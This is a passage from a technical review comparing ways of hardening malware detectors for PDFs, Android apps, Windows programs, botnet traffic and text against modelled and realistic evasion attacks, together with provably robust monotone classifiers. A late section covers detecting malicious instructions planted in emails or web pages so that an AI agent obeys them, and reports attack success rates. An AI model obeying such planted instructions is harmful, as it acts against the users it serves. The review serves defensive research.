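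Liu and colleagues also flipped bits directly in the vectors. CFR withstood 94% of the attacks by a program that followed the classifier's gradient, and 71% of those by a genetic search that used only the scores. An attacker with full access could also run the genetic search, so the lower figure is a better guide to how well CFR resists an attacker with inside knowledge. But many of the successful vectors may not yield a malicious PDF that evades the detector. Chen and colleagues ran a gradient attack on 13 neural network detectors, and it succeeded with more than 99% of the vectors on average. When they built PDFs from a sample of those vectors, only about 6% both evaded the detector and remained malicious.

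The false alarms are harder to dismiss because they involve ordinary documents. CFR wrongly flagged 4.96% of benign files in Contagio and 12.59% in a more recent collection, where it still caught about 97% of the malware. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase partly to benign PDFs having changed faster than malicious ones since the training data were collected.

The best version of their graph-based detector stopped all of the Reverse Mimicry attacks, but when they removed the graph and averaged the descriptions of the objects, it stopped none. The choice of representation made more difference here than any retraining method had. However, these attacks were designed for older detectors, and an attack that moves exploits around the graph might do better.

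### Why CFR survived without its conserved features

The custom attack, which hides conserved features, defeated the classifier that used only those features, but only 2% of the files evaded CFR. If conserved features make CFR robust, it should have failed too. Tong and colleagues call the result surprising and tentatively suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution, and may help only if they adequately capture what attackers can do in the feature space. In the early version of the study, they argued more broadly that CFR succeeded against MalGAN because an abstract attack model isn't tied to the behavior of any particular attack program.

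Ordinary feature-space retraining (FSR), with no features fixed, stopped all of the custom attacks. In this test, therefore, fixing the conserved features added no protection beyond what retraining already gave.

Redundancy is one possible explanation, though Tong and colleagues did not test it. The finished CFR classifier still uses all 135 features. With PDFRate-B's setting of γ = 0.01, losing four features reduces a file's similarity to a stored copy of the original from 1 to exp(−0.04), or about 0.96. The remaining features may easily be enough to identify the file, whereas a classifier that uses only the four conserved features has no features left.

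Another possibility is that retraining makes the detector more likely to flag anything unfamiliar. Retraining adds many malicious vectors that resemble benign files, so the region the classifier accepts may shrink to little more than the benign training examples. The detector could then flag a file with strangely spelled names even if it found no sign of a script. In the similarity formula, a file unlike every stored example scores close to the constant b, and the detector flags it if b is positive. CFR's false alarms on newer documents fit this explanation, although they come from Hidost and the custom attack was on PDFRate-B. Some designers deliberately build detectors that flag unfamiliar files. *VAPD* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses anomaly detection, which looks for departures from what is normal.

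If redundancy is the explanation, it would protect a detector with few drawbacks until the attacker hides more features, but a detector that simply flags unfamiliar files would keep raising false alarms as ordinary documents change.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by respelling the same names in recent PDFs, both benign and malicious. Researchers would set each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate on unaltered files, then run both sets of respelled files through the original PDFRate-B, FSR, CFR and a version retrained with four randomly chosen features fixed. If redundancy is the main reason, the original detector should also survive the attack, and the respelled benign files should still pass. If the retrained detectors tend to flag files that look unfamiliar, they should flag many of the benign ones too. If the choice of conserved features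 matters even when the attacker hides them, CFR should do better than the version with random features fixed.

The experiment should also increase the number of respelled names step by step. Tong and colleagues could have respelled all the text in each file, but stopped at seven names because they were concerned about file size. A real attacker may not mind a larger file, and could combine the respelling with a search like EvadeML's to find which other features the detector still relies on.

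## The same test on Android apps, network traffic and text

Nearly all the evidence from working files so far concerns PDFs. Later studies made the same comparison on Android apps, Windows programs, network traffic and text. They hardened one copy of a detector against modelled attacks and another against realisable ones, then attacked both.

### Drebin and a classifier with capped weights

Most research on Android detectors uses Drebin's binary features. Four of its eight feature sets come from the manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, app components (such as screens and background services) and the kinds of system message the app responds to. The other four come from the code: restricted API calls, the permissions the code actually uses, suspicious API calls and network addresses. The number of features grows with the collection of apps. Arp's had 545,000 features, while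 Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report 1,461,078 in *DeepTrust* for the 75,000 training apps of a competition they entered.

Drebin's original classifier is linear, so an attacker who knows the weights can simply change the features that matter most. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, found that two well-chosen changes were enough to lower its detection rate to 60%. Their alternative, Sec-SVM, limits how much any one feature can count:

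minimise ½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)) subject to l_k ≤ w_k ≤ u_k for every feature k

Here l_k and u_k are the lowest and highest weights that the designer allows for feature k, and C sets how heavily training errors count. The formula follows *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020). Globerson and Roweis also wanted a classifier that doesn't rely on a few strong features.

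A cap on the weights sets a minimum number of flips for evasion. The spam message in the five-word filter scores 4, and two flips get it through because "link" alone has a weight of 3. If a filter with many more words gave a message the same score but capped every weight at 0.5, eight flips could lower the score only to 0, so evasion would take at least nine. On Drebin's features, Sec-SVM's detection rate fell to 60% only after 15 changes, compared with two for the ordinary classifier.

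Needing fifteen changes hardly hinders an attacker who can add features with almost no effort. McFadden and colleagues later tested both classifiers against an attack that adds whatever code most lowers the score of a similar classifier. The attack evaded the ordinary classifier 99.1% of the time and Sec-SVM 98.7% of the time. Sec-SVM helped more against an attacker who added code at random, reducing the success rate from 74.2% to 54.3%.

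### When a modified app still works

Pierazzi and colleagues used their four conditions (an available change, preserved function, a plausible appearance and survival of preprocessing) to compare attacks in many domains, from images and audio to PDFs and Android apps. Attackers can preserve function by running the altered program to check it, as EvadeML does, or by making only changes that should be harmless by design. Pierazzi's group took the second approach in their own attack on Drebin and Sec-SVM. They copied code from benign apps into malware and arranged for it never to run. The malware keeps all its original code, so the attack is add-only.

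Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, re-examined published attacks on Android detectors and found that many of them, though designed to keep the app working, produced apps that failed to build, crashed or no longer did what the original did. Copying whole pieces of code also added many features the attacker hadn't intended. Earlier researchers often checked only that an altered app could be installed and started, which proves little about malware that works in the background. Scano and colleagues instead ran the original and the altered app on a real phone and compared their logs and API calls.

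They conclude that earlier studies overestimated attack success, but their own more careful attack still had high success rates against four detectors and roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners.

Other researchers still test attacks only on feature vectors. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025), in *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, used one language model to choose Drebin features to add and another to judge whether the result looked malicious. The attack succeeded up to 97% of the time, with about three attempts per item, and adversarial training cut its success by more than 30% on average. They never removed an original feature, but they also didn't build the modified apps, so the attacks were only simulated.

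### The PDF experiment repeated on Android

Berger and colleagues closely followed the design used by Tong's group. They trained the detectors on about 60,000 benign and 4,300 malicious apps, and used 40 malicious apps to generate attacks and another 100 for testing. One modelled attacker used coordinate greedy search, and another flipped randomly chosen features until the classifier made a mistake.

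Berger and colleagues' realisable attacks changed the apps themselves. One hid a random selection of suspicious calls, strings and addresses in the code, and another encrypted text strings. A third hid all the permission requests in the manifest, and a fourth hid a random selection of them. The attacks were tested on a linear classifier and a neural network, both using Drebin's features. The table gives evasion robustness in percent, and its last column is for detectors retrained on the same realisable attack used to test them.

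| Detector | Attack | Original | Retrained, greedy search | Retrained, random flips | Retrained, real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Hide code features | 65 | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Linear | Encrypt strings | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Linear | Hide all permissions | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
| Linear | Hide some permissions | 47 | 59 | 53 | 84 |
| Network | Hide code features | 77 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
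| Network | Encrypt strings | 84 | 84 | 83 | 84 |
| Network | Hide all permissions | 61 | 50 | 62 | 88 |
| Network | Hide some permissions | 59 | 51 | 63 | 81 |

The difference is clearest for the attack that hides all permission requests. Retraining with greedy search left the linear detector 35 points behind the one retrained on the real attack, and the network 38 points behind. Berger and colleagues point out that permissions carry large weights in these detectors and that other attacks seldom change them. By contrast, retraining has little to correct for string encryption, because Drebin doesn't record many of the strings and the attack often leaves the vector unchanged.

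With only 100 test apps, differences of a few points mean little. The undefended network stopped 61% of the attacks that hid all permissions in one experiment and 58% in another, so the two-point loss on encrypted strings is no evidence that greedy retraining weakens the network. The 11-point loss on hidden permissions is harder to dismiss as noise, especially since the network also lost 8 points on the random version.

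Berger and colleagues also report a 96-point gap for MaMaDroid, a detector whose features are not binary. It records how often calls to one family of code lead to calls to another, and moving code around inside an app shifts many of these frequencies at once. After retraining on modelled attacks, MaMaDroid still stopped none of the realisable attacks, while retraining on the realisable attacks raised its robustness to 77% against one version and 96% against the other. The modelled attacker in the greedy search changed one frequency at a time in steps of 0.01, so retraining against a model that made larger changes, or several at once, might have worked better.

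The percentages aren't directly comparable with those for PDFs because EvadeML uses the detector's scores to choose its changes, whereas these Android attacks apply a fixed kind of change without querying the detector. That probably explains why the original Drebin detectors stopped 42% to 84% of the Android attacks, while EvadeML got 98 of 100 files past Hidost.

Retraining on a single real attack had been a poor defence for PDFs. On the linear Android detector it worked better:

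| Training attack | Code features hidden | Strings encrypted | All permissions hidden | Some permissions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide code features | +25 | +4 | +33 | +24 |
| Encrypt strings | +21 | +10 | +9 | 0 |
| Hide all permissions | +15 | +9 | +46 | +42 |
| Hide some permissions | +29 | +11 | +45 | +41 |

These are changes in evasion robustness, in percentage points. Training on the attacks with a random element gave the broadest protection, perhaps because each round produced different examples. Protection carried over less well in the network, where training on either of the code attacks lowered robustness to the permission attacks by 5 to 7 points.

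### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, made the comparison in three domains and got a different result in each. Their main motive was that realistic attacks take much longer to run. On Windows malware, one modelled attack took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, a program that alters the malware itself, took 45.3 seconds. Producing 10,000 training examples would take 20 seconds with the modelled attack and more than five days with AIMED.

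For text, they used a small language model called DistilBERT to classify film reviews, tweets and news stories. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces important words with synonyms. The cheaper attack misspells them. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, on texts altered by TextFooler:

| Data | No hardening | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
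| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News stories | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |

Training on misspellings helped on all three collections, but much less than training on synonyms. Generating four times as many misspelled examples did not help further. Training on TextFooler also made the classifiers more robust to PWWS, a different synonym attack. On the tweets, accuracy under PWWS rose from 18.5% to 45.0%, compared with 28.0% after training on misspellings.

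Dyrmishi and colleagues call the misspellings unrealistic because a spelling checker removed 87.4% of them. But spammers may not care whether a spelling checker can remove their misspellings, and the people in Ke's experiment often made edits of this kind. The text result is therefore less useful as evidence about realism than as evidence that training on one kind of edit gives limited protection against another.

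The botnet test produced the opposite result. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and the detector tries to recognise its traffic from features such as the number of bytes sent and connections made. In realistic traffic, related features must satisfy equations. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The FENCE attack adjusts related features together so that such equations hold. The modelled attack, PGD (projected gradient descent), follows the same gradients but does not enforce the equations, and none of its examples satisfied them.

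Even so, training on PGD stopped every FENCE attack on all three botnets in the data. The undefended detector had stopped none of the attacks on traffic from the Neris botnet. Training on FENCE also stopped every attack but reduced ordinary performance slightly more. For the Virut botnet, the AUC was 80.0% before hardening, 78.8% after training on PGD and 71.9% after training on FENCE.

This success has two limitations. For a third botnet, Rbot, the detector's AUC was only 63.5%, and a detector that close to chance could stop every attack by flagging almost everything. More importantly, FENCE is itself a feature-space attack. Its vectors satisfy the known constraints, but Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't send altered traffic through a network. The two attacks also resemble each other far more than coordinate greedy search resembles EvadeML.

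On Windows malware, training the detector on modelled attacks did not protect it against AIMED. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried PGD and MoEvA2, a much slower attack that satisfies constraints supplied by its user, but those constraints evidently left out something important.

To explain the three results, they measured the direction and size of the changes. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. For botnets, it averaged 0.88 to 0.97 between PGD and FENCE. For Windows malware, the modelled and real attacks went in different directions, and the modelled changes were much smaller. These measurements fit the complete success on botnets and the failure on malware, but they don't explain the text result. Similarity was 0.89 for film reviews and 0.92 for tweets, about the same as for botnets, and the sizes of the changes matched more closely,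 yet the protection was only partial.

For text, how widely the examples spread is a better explanation. The misspelled reviews clustered in a few places in the classifier's internal representation, while the synonym versions were spread out. A modelled attack can have the right average direction but still cover little of the relevant region.

### An attacker that learns what to add

McFadden and colleagues ran the largest of these studies in 2026. Their attack program, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial and error. It has a collection of code fragments from benign apps. At each step it either adds one to the malware or submits the malware to the detector. It receives a large reward for evading the detector and a small penalty for each addition and each failed submission, so it learns to limit both. It practises on a substitute detector that the attacker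 trained on other data, then attacks the real one, which returns only the label "benign" or "malicious".

The data were 224,965 apps from Google Play, published between 2021 and 2024, about 10% of them malware. McFadden and colleagues trained seven classifiers, including the linear one, Sec-SVM, a random forest and several neural networks. They used three sets of binary features: 10,000 selected Drebin features; APIGraph, which merges API calls that do similar things and has 11,912 features; and RAMDA, which has only 379. With two training years, this gave 42 kinds of detector. Each could serve as the substitute or the target, which made 1,764 combinations.

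REPLICANT evaded detection within 20 queries 78.8% of the time on average. When the substitute and the target had the same design, features and training period, the rate was 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 queries. When all three differed, it was 73.0%. Merging similar API calls, as APIGraph does, offered almost no protection. With matched designs, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time on APIGraph's features and 98.8% on Drebin's.

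Three earlier Android attacks, given the same fragments and the same limited information, succeeded between 56.6% and 65.2% of the time. A version of REPLICANT that chose everything at random succeeded 59.4% of the time. Learning therefore contributed about 19 percentage points to REPLICANT's success rate, and the rest came from having thousands of harmless fragments to add. An operator assessing a detector's vulnerability should consider what attackers can change before considering how cleverly they choose their changes.

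The 78.8% success rate also depends on which apps count as malware. McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least two of the many commercial scanners on VirusTotal flagged it. When they required four, the success rate rose to 94.1%. Their substitute models were then more accurate, so practice against them was more useful.

They worked out in advance which features each fragment adds and calculated the resulting vectors, rather than building and running every altered app. The evidence is stronger than a simulation that flips features freely, because every change corresponds to code that somebody could insert, but weaker than EvadeML's, because they didn't confirm each result in a sandbox. McFadden and colleagues argue that fragments from real apps are available and plausible, and that adding code preserves what the malware does. This argument doesn't cover preprocessing, which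 might strip out unused code. Scano's findings also cast doubt on how many of the apps would build and run, especially after many additions.

### Training against the learned attacker

In separate tests on Drebin features, McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier. They hardened each classifier in 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker from scratch, then trained the classifier on every evasion the attacker had found during its training. For comparison, they hardened other copies of the classifiers with the earlier attack by Pierazzi's group, which always adds the fragment that lowers the classifier's score most. The table gives the average attack success rate over the seven classifiers.

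| Training | Attack by REPLICANT | Earlier greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Evasions by REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Evasions by the greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT's evasions protected the detectors against both REPLICANT and the greedy attack, which was absent from training. Training on the greedy attack gave weaker protection, even against the greedy attack itself. The greedy method keeps returning to a small set of fragments, while REPLICANT tries many as it learns. Al-Dujaili's experiments on Windows programs had given similar results. These findings are averages, and results varied widely between detectors. Against detectors trained on REPLICANT's evasions, the greedy attack succeeded 3.7% of the time for the random forest and 51.2% of the time for one of the neural networks.

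The attack absent from training still used the same fragments, so McFadden and colleagues ran another test in which the defender trained with only half of them. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had the same half, and its success rate rose to 91.3% as the attacker gained the rest. For detectors trained on the greedy attack, the success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

This result limits the value of all the low percentages in the table. The hardened detectors had learned to detect malware despite particular additions, but not despite additions in general. Gourdeau's theoretical results raise a similar concern about training that covers less than the attacker can do. Attackers can always collect more code from benign apps, because those apps are public.

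Hardening also reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat. In the first month after training, the average F1 score was 80.4 without hardening, 74.8 after hardening with REPLICANT's evasions and 77.3 after hardening with the greedy attack's. Sec-SVM's score fell the most, from 78.7 to 60.8. The random forest lost only 1.5 points and was the most robust of the seven classifiers, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

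Malware also changes when nobody is deliberately attacking the detector. Over three years without updates, the average F1 score was 26.7 for the original detectors and 29.5 for the hardened ones. Labelling 400 new apps each month raised the hardened detectors' score to 47.9, but it also raised an old white-box attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%, because the new data contained no evasions. When McFadden and colleagues added fresh evasions at every update, the F1 score was 49.0 and the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time. The attackers kept using the strategy they had learned at the start, so the 0.6% doesn't measure how well the detectors would resist an attacker who keeps adapting.

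### A competition with separate tracks for vectors and apps

Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised a competition for robust Android malware detectors at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Teams could enter any of three tracks. In one, the attacker edited Drebin vectors, and in another, the attacker modified app files while preserving their function. The last measured how well detectors performed on newer apps.

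Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who won the vector track, report that teams trained their detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019 and that the tests for both attack tracks used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. A detector could flag at most 1% of the benign apps. In the vector track, the attacker knew the features, saw the detector's scores and could submit as many queries as needed. In the app track, the attacker didn't know the model or its features. The table gives the share of malware detected when each attack could change at most 100 features.

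| Detector | No attack | Vectors edited | Apps modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% (unofficial) |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The rankings in the two tracks agreed only in part. Sec-SVM beat SVM-CB, which beat Drebin, in both. SVM-CB also limits weights, but on features that are unstable over time. C-PCT came next to last against edited vectors but first among the official entries against modified apps, even though its designers meant it to keep old knowledge while learning from new data, not to resist evasion. Sec-SVM did better than C-PCT against edited vectors but caught only a third as much modified malware.

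It's unclear why C-PCT's ranking changed so much between the tracks, because the app attacker had to keep the malware working and also knew much less about the detector. A fairer comparison would give both attackers the same information. The ranking also depends on the attacker's budget, since C-PCT narrowly beat SVM-CB when the vector attacker could change only 25 features.

DeepTrust would have won both tracks, but its designers did not enter the part of the competition that used modified apps and ran that test themselves. It contains two neural networks trained on attacks of different strength, plus an anomaly detector. It passes an app from one to the next depending on their confidence, and reports only one network's score. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say this frustrates an attacker who follows the score step by step. Such a defence might make the score less useful to an attacker without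 making evasion much harder, so an attack designed for the sequence would be a more convincing test. Even the existing attack got four-fifths of the malware past DeepTrust in the vector track.

DeepTrust also raised about 49 false alarms among the 5,000 benign apps, compared with 18 for Drebin. Drebin had the worst results under attack but came first in the track on newer apps, which tested how well detectors handle ordinary change. C-PCT came last in that track.

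### Detecting malicious instructions in text

In the most recent comparison, the attacker plants commands in emails or web pages that an AI agent may read and obey. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a detector that checks each sentence and removes suspicious ones before the agent sees them. The detector represents a sentence's meaning as an embedding, a long list of real numbers, so the features aren't binary. It also computes how much the embedding of the user's request and the whole text changes when the sentence is removed, because a sentence such as "Transfer the money" may be harmless or alarming depending on the request.

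Liu and colleagues hardened the detector by training it on altered examples, which they produced in two ways. The modelled attack shifts each number in the embedding slightly in the direction that increases the detector's loss, even if no sentence has the resulting embedding. In the realisable alternative, a language model paraphrases the malicious sentences. A setting α controls how much of the training uses altered examples. Raising α generally makes attacks less successful, but the agent also completes fewer of its legitimate tasks.

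They tested the complete agent as well as the detector. The attacks came from AutoDojo, a program that keeps rewriting an instruction in response to how the defended agent behaves. On the AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time without a defence and 8.0% with the unhardened detector. The agent completed 65.8% of its ordinary tasks without the detector and 57.6% with it. Hardening the detector could reduce attack success on these tasks to zero, with a modest further drop in ordinary tasks completed.

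Both kinds of training produced nearly the same trade-off between security and completed tasks, though training with paraphrases usually preserved slightly more of the tasks. The right setting varied a good deal with the type of task. Hardening greatly improved security in banking tasks and barely reduced the number completed, but in GitHub tasks it improved security only a little and reduced completion a lot.

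Liu and colleagues take the near-tie as a sign that methods developed for feature-space attacks may be useful here. It is weaker support for modelled attacks than it seems, because the language model wrote its paraphrases without any feedback from the detector, which made the realisable training much milder than the attacks in the test. Tong's group had compared modelled training with training on EvadeML, a far more demanding standard. The unhardened detector also stopped most attacks, which left less room for a difference to appear.

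### Where the results agree and conflict

In these studies, hardening protects mainly against changes like those in the training data. McFadden's test with new code fragments shows this most directly, and the PDF detectors trained on EvadeML failed similarly against other attacks. Training on one real attack sometimes helps against another because the attacks make similar changes. TextFooler and PWWS both replace words with synonyms, and hiding some permissions resembles hiding all of them. The linear Drebin detector is a partial exception, because training it on hidden permissions also helped against hidden code.

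The benefit of training on modelled attacks varied across these studies. It gave complete protection in the botnet test, did about as well as paraphrases for malicious instructions, helped somewhat on Drebin and in Dyrmishi's text experiments, and was useless for MaMaDroid and Windows malware. The similarity between the modelled and real attacks fits these results better than the difference between binary and real-valued features, since real-valued features appear at both extremes. In the botnet test, both attacks were gradient methods applied to the same vectors. On Windows malware, the real attack made larger changes than the modelled one, and in other directions.

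None of the studies ran the same modelled attack with and without conserved features held fixed, as the main PDF experiment did. Some came close, such as Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who restricted their training attacks because removing certain features can break an app, and REPLICANT, which never removes anything. But no one has shown that a tested list of conserved features makes the same difference for Android as it did for SL2013 and Hidost.

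The Android studies also disagree about what an attacker can do. REPLICANT only adds features, so a monotone classifier would stop it completely. Berger's attackers hide features while the app keeps using the permissions or calls behind them, and a monotone classifier gives no guarantee against that. Scano's attack adds some features and hides others, so it is a harder test than either of the other studies used.

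## Detectors with proofs of robustness

The results on Android apps, text and network traffic depend on particular attack programs, whereas a proof covers every attack in a stated class. The easiest class to handle is add-only attacks, which can change features from zero to one but not from one to zero.

In the five-word filter, this attacker can only add "meeting" and "invoice" to the message "free, prize, link". Adding both lowers the score from 4 to 1, so the message stays flagged. It stays flagged only because the filter has so few words. If the filter also had the word "minutes", with a weight of −2, adding all three office words would lower the score to −1. Real filters have thousands of words, many with negative weights.

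Adding a feature never lowers a monotone classifier's score, so an attacker can't evade it by adding features. A linear classifier is monotone if none of its weights are negative. The filter that gives each sales word a weight of 2, ignores the office words and has a bias of −1 is monotone, so padding a flagged message can't get it past the filter.

That filter also blocks a colleague's note containing "link" and "meeting", which the original filter delivered. A monotone classifier can't treat "meeting" as evidence that a message is benign, so if it flags a message with only "link", it must also flag one with both words. In general, if it flags a malicious item, it must also flag every benign item that has all of that item's features.

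### Features that attackers can change in only one direction

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used this idea to defend Windows malware detectors. For each yes/no feature in an existing list, they asked which changes an attacker could easily make without breaking the malware. They dropped the feature if it was easy to change in both directions, and reversed it if only the change from 1 to 0 was easy. For example, anyone can strip Microsoft's digital signature from a program, but malware authors can hardly obtain one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing.

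Incer and colleagues had to merge other features. Attackers often use a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, and can easily switch from one packer to another, so a single feature for any packer replaced the separate features for each. Similarly, one feature covered a library whether the program loaded it at the start or while running. Merging removes the benefit of cross-substitution, as it does for synonyms in spam. They also converted counts into series of yes/no features such as "opened at least 32 files", which attackers can switch on by opening more files but can't easily switch off. About 100,000 of the 200,000 features remained.

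Incer and colleagues trained the classifier on reports from the scanning service VirusTotal, using a collection of 1.1 million programs, and tested it on scans made after the training period. Averaged over five test periods, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. They call the difference of about 13 points the cost of security. The discarded features and the monotone constraint both contribute to it, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

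The monotone classifier catches more malware overall than the ordinary classifier when attackers use added features to hide more than 17% of the malware that the ordinary classifier would catch. If a share q of that malware escapes, the ordinary classifier's detection rate falls from 74.6% to 74.6(1 − q)%, compared with 61.9% for the monotone classifier.

Incer and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the loss of accuracy. Their combined detector flags a program if either the monotone classifier or an ordinary one does. Any program the monotone classifier flags is still guaranteed to be flagged after any of the permitted changes. In one test, the combined detector caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 74% at 0.9% for the ordinary classifier alone. The monotone classifier alone caught 56% of the malware, so the guarantee covered about three-quarters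 of the combined detector's detections. It did not cover the rest, which made up 17% of the malware.

The guarantee doesn't cover new malware that the detector fails to recognise in the first place. A monotone classifier trained on data up to February 2014 detected 56.7% of malware in the next test period but only 32.7% in the period that began in June. The ordinary classifier fell from 69.3% to 44.8%.

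### Ordering programs by what attackers can do

Gimenez and colleagues generalize the argument. Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and write P ≤ P′ if a sequence of transformations from M, of any length, turns program P into program P′. Many pairs of programs can't be compared this way, and some programs can be turned into each other. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every P′ with P ≤ P′.

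If no transformation in M lowers any feature, then P ≤ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), where φ maps programs to feature vectors. If the classifier f is also monotone, then f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so whenever the score of P reaches the threshold, the score of P′ does too.

Many common features don't meet the first condition. An attacker may be unable to remove readable text from a program, but can reduce the proportion of any character by adding text without it. Adding text can therefore evade a detector that uses proportions, even if its classifier is monotone.

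One way to meet the condition is to discard whatever the attacker can change. *Burning the Adversarial Bridges* proposes removing padding, easily altered header information and unused bytes before extracting features. If the removal is exact, a padded file has the same vector as the original, so padding cannot change its classification. The detector has no such proof of resistance to inserted sections. Its AUC was 88.3% on ordinary files and 88.2% under a combination of attacks.

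Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. In the proof, they assume that the attacker can't lower the detector's score, but their definition of robustness only requires the verdict to stay "malicious". A simpler construction avoids this problem by using the detector's verdict as the only feature, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign". For a robust detector, no transformation in M can change this feature from 1 to 0, and a classifier that repeats it is monotone.

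The converse shows that requiring classifiers to be monotone doesn't rule out any robust detector in principle, if the designer can choose the features freely. But it doesn't help the designer find good features, because its construction starts from a detector that is already robust.

### Learning features that known attacks can't lower

The model ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation) learns suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose a detector counts calls to the Windows functions CreateFile and CreateFileEx separately. An attacker who replaces one CreateFile call with CreateFileEx lowers the first count by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the first count isn't safe to use. But the sum of the two counts stays the same, and adding calls can only raise it.

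ERDALT's first layer, L, computes weighted sums of the original features and passes them to a monotone neural network. For each example attack, the training program calculates the change in the feature vector,

δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P)

where T is the transformation, and penalises the layer if any component of L(δ) is negative. A series of transformations changes the features by δ₁ + … + δₙ. Because L is linear, the sums change by L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ). If none of these terms has a negative component, the network's inputs can't fall, and neither can its score.

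The proof of ERDALT's robustness requires a finite set of possible changes, all known during training. In practice the designer only has examples of these changes, so Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as empirically robust rather than certified.

The method also works better with counts than with yes/no features. If a program contains both calls, replacing every CreateFile call with the other call changes the binary vector from (1,1) to (0,1), and the sum falls from 2 to 1. The weight on CreateFile can't be positive, or this change would lower the output, and it can't be negative, or adding calls would lower it. The weight therefore has to be zero, which means the detector can't use the feature. The feature "either call is present" would solve the problem, but it isn't a weighted sum of the two binary features, so the designer would have to create it beforehand, as Incer and colleagues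 did for packers and imports.

### What the experiments measured

Gimenez and colleagues trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs. They tested each detector by running eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs it had recognised. They compared EMBER, a standard set of thousands of features, with 40 features chosen by hand because an attacker without the source code can't easily lower their values. The table shows their main results, where "robustness" is the share of the 200 programs for which every attack failed.

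| Features | Classifier | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hand-chosen | Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 hand-chosen | Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 hand-chosen | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| EMBER | Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER, selected | Monotone trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| EMBER, selected | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
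| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The selected features are those that none of 1,033 example attacks had lowered.

Monotonicity alone did not help on the full EMBER set, where attackers can lower many of the features. The monotone network was less robust than the ordinary one and was worse at detecting malware. Adding ERDALT's linear layer to the monotone network raised robustness from 71.5% to 96.0%. The linear layer without the monotone constraint gave 91.0%, so most of the improvement came from the layer's features.

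On the hand-chosen features, both networks stopped every attack. The monotone network's AUC was 21 points lower, but it is provably robust to all transformations that can't lower those 40 features. The ordinary network's 100% is only a test result, as is the random forest's 100% on selected features, because a forest can give a program a lower maliciousness score when a feature rises. If attacks succeeded against 1.5% of programs, a test on 200 programs would still find no successes about one time in 20.

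For many operators, the random forest would still be the better choice because it has an AUC of 95.2% and none of the eight attacks succeeded against it. Whether the monotone network is worth using depends on how likely attackers are to find transformations that these attacks didn't use.

### A smaller cost on Android

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced the drawbacks of monotonicity by applying the constraint only to the last step. Their detector, MalSets, uses a language model's text encoder and a small neural network to turn the text of each Drebin feature into a list of numbers. It keeps the largest number at each position across the app's features, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights.

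Suppose an app's features produce the pairs (3,0), (1,2) and (0,1), so the maxima are (3,2). If the attacker adds a feature with the pair (2,5), the maxima become (3,5). An added feature can raise a maximum but can't lower one. The encoder and the small network therefore don't need to be monotone and can learn complicated patterns.

Herzog and colleagues tested the detectors on Google Play apps over 30 months, adding 400 newly labelled apps to the training data each month. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores when there is no attacker.

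| Design | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

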